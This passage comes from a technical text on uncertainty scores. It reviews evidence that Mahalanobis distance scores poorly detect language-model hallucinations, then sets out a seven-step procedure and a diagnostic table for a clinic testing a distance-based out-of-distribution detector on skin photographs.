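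In the largest recent comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores on hallucinations by language models. Depending on the task, a hallucination is a claim unsupported either by the supplied text or by the knowledge expected from the model's training. They used three models and four tasks, including answering short factual questions and summarising documents. They fitted the Mahalanobis distances to the models' internal representations of a separate training set.

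The Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance were both among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. A third density score was among the five worst in seven combinations. The probability that a model assigned to its own answer was a much stronger baseline and took little extra computation.

Agnimo and colleagues offer a plausible reason. A distance measures how typical a response is, and a hallucinated response need not be atypical, because it comes from the same model as a correct one. If a model gives the wrong opening year for a bridge, that answer may have almost the same representation as the right one. They also mention possible causes such as the choice of layer and training data. Each training set had only 1,000 examples, which is few for fitting a covariance matrix to representations with thousands of dimensions.

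Their results also show why a comparison should include a trivial baseline. When the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had to stay faithful to a supplied text, response length was the best predictor of hallucination, with an AUROC of 0.75. The share of responses with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucinations little better than chance.

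Distances may still be useful as one input to a trained error predictor. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier results of density scores for text generation as "notably low". It computes a Mahalanobis distance for each token (a word or word fragment) at every layer, averages each layer's distances over the response, and feeds these averages to a supervised model. Like DEUP, this approach needs examples with known errors.

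The newer comparisons strengthen the case that distance scores are better at finding unfamiliar inputs than wrong predictions, and they extend it to text. The evidence on text is limited because Agnimo and colleagues used three small, older models. For one of the four tasks, they used responses that people had already checked for hallucinations, keeping only those from the three small open-weight models among the six available. Rankings also changed a lot between tasks, so a user cannot choose a score for a new task from the overall average.

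### A test procedure

The clinic can test a distance score in seven steps:

1. Name the decision that the score will drive, such as asking for another photograph or referring a case to a dermatologist.
2. Collect familiar photographs that played no part in training the network or fitting the score, along with near shifts, such as rashes or lesions from another hospital's camera, and far shifts, such as carpets.
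3. Measure the AUROC for detecting near and far shifts separately.
4. Measure the AUROC for ranking errors, once on the familiar photographs and once on shifted photographs that have a correct diagnosis.
5. Repeat both measurements for softmax entropy, an ensemble of three to five networks and a trivial baseline, such as image brightness.
6. Repeat everything for several training seeds, and report the spread as well as the average.
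7. Set the threshold on familiar photographs that are in neither the fitting data nor the final test set.

Near and far shifts need separate results because an average can hide a failure on one of them. In their work on nearest-neighbour detectors, Liu and colleagues note that distance-based methods perform well on far-OOD inputs but poorly on inputs close to the training classes. Testing on ordinary images also doesn't measure robustness to deliberate attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that even strong near-OOD detectors are vulnerable to adversarial inputs.

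Images of carpets are not useful in Step 4 because none of the network's possible answers is correct for them. Photographs from another camera are more informative because the network will classify some correctly and others incorrectly. If these were pooled with the familiar photographs, the score would get a better result for distinguishing the cameras, even if it can't identify wrong predictions, as in the six-input example.

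The clinic also cannot work out from the AUROC how many false alarms to expect, because that depends on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1% of 10,000 uploads are not lesions, and the detector catches 80% of them at a threshold that accepts 95% of lesions. It flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar uploads and 495 lesions, so only about one flag in seven is correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a request for another photograph, but not if it leads to a biopsy.

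Small test sets can make differences between scores look more certain than they are. If the network misclassifies 10% of 500 photographs, the test contains only 50 errors, and an AUROC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.08. The clinic can compare two scores more precisely by drawing many random resamples of the test set and computing the difference in AUROC on each, as Agnimo and colleagues did. Repeating the test over seeds shows how much results vary between training runs, but measuring the effect of different training data would also require retraining on new samples.

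A threshold is uncertain for the same reason. If the clinic sets it to flag 5% of 500 familiar photographs, it may flag about 3% to 7% of new familiar ones. Setting it on the training photographs is worse, because their features usually lie closer to the centroids than those of new photographs, so the detector will flag too many familiar cases.

| Bad result | What it probably indicates |
|---|---|
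| The score misses far shifts | The features have lost the difference, or the distance formula fits them badly |
| It detects far shifts but misses near ones | The relevant differences lie in a few directions, and variation in the others hides them |
| It detects shifts but ranks errors poorly on familiar photographs | The distance mostly reflects variation that does not affect the diagnosis |
| It ranks errors well only when familiar and shifted photographs are pooled | The score detects the shift, not the individual errors |
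| It is no better than softmax entropy or brightness | The distance adds nothing for this decision |
| The ensemble is much better | Disagreement between training runs contains information that the distance leaves out |
| Results vary widely between seeds | An average says little about the one network that the clinic will use |
| The threshold flags far more new familiar photographs than planned | The clinic set it on fitting data, or its patients or cameras have changed |

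If the score misses a shift, a linear classifier trained on the features, like the one Li and colleagues used, can help show whether the problem is in the features or the distance formula. If the errors occur mostly in one type of lesion and every score is low for them, the likely cause is systematic bias, and the checks on held-out groups described earlier are needed.

A score that fails for one decision may still be good enough for another. If the Mahalanobis distance detects rashes but ranks errors poorly, the clinic could use it to request new photographs and use softmax entropy to choose cases for the dermatologist. Each score needs its own threshold. If each flags 5% of familiar photographs, together they will flag between 5% and 10%, depending on how many photographs both flag. The clinic should therefore measure the combined rate before setting either threshold.
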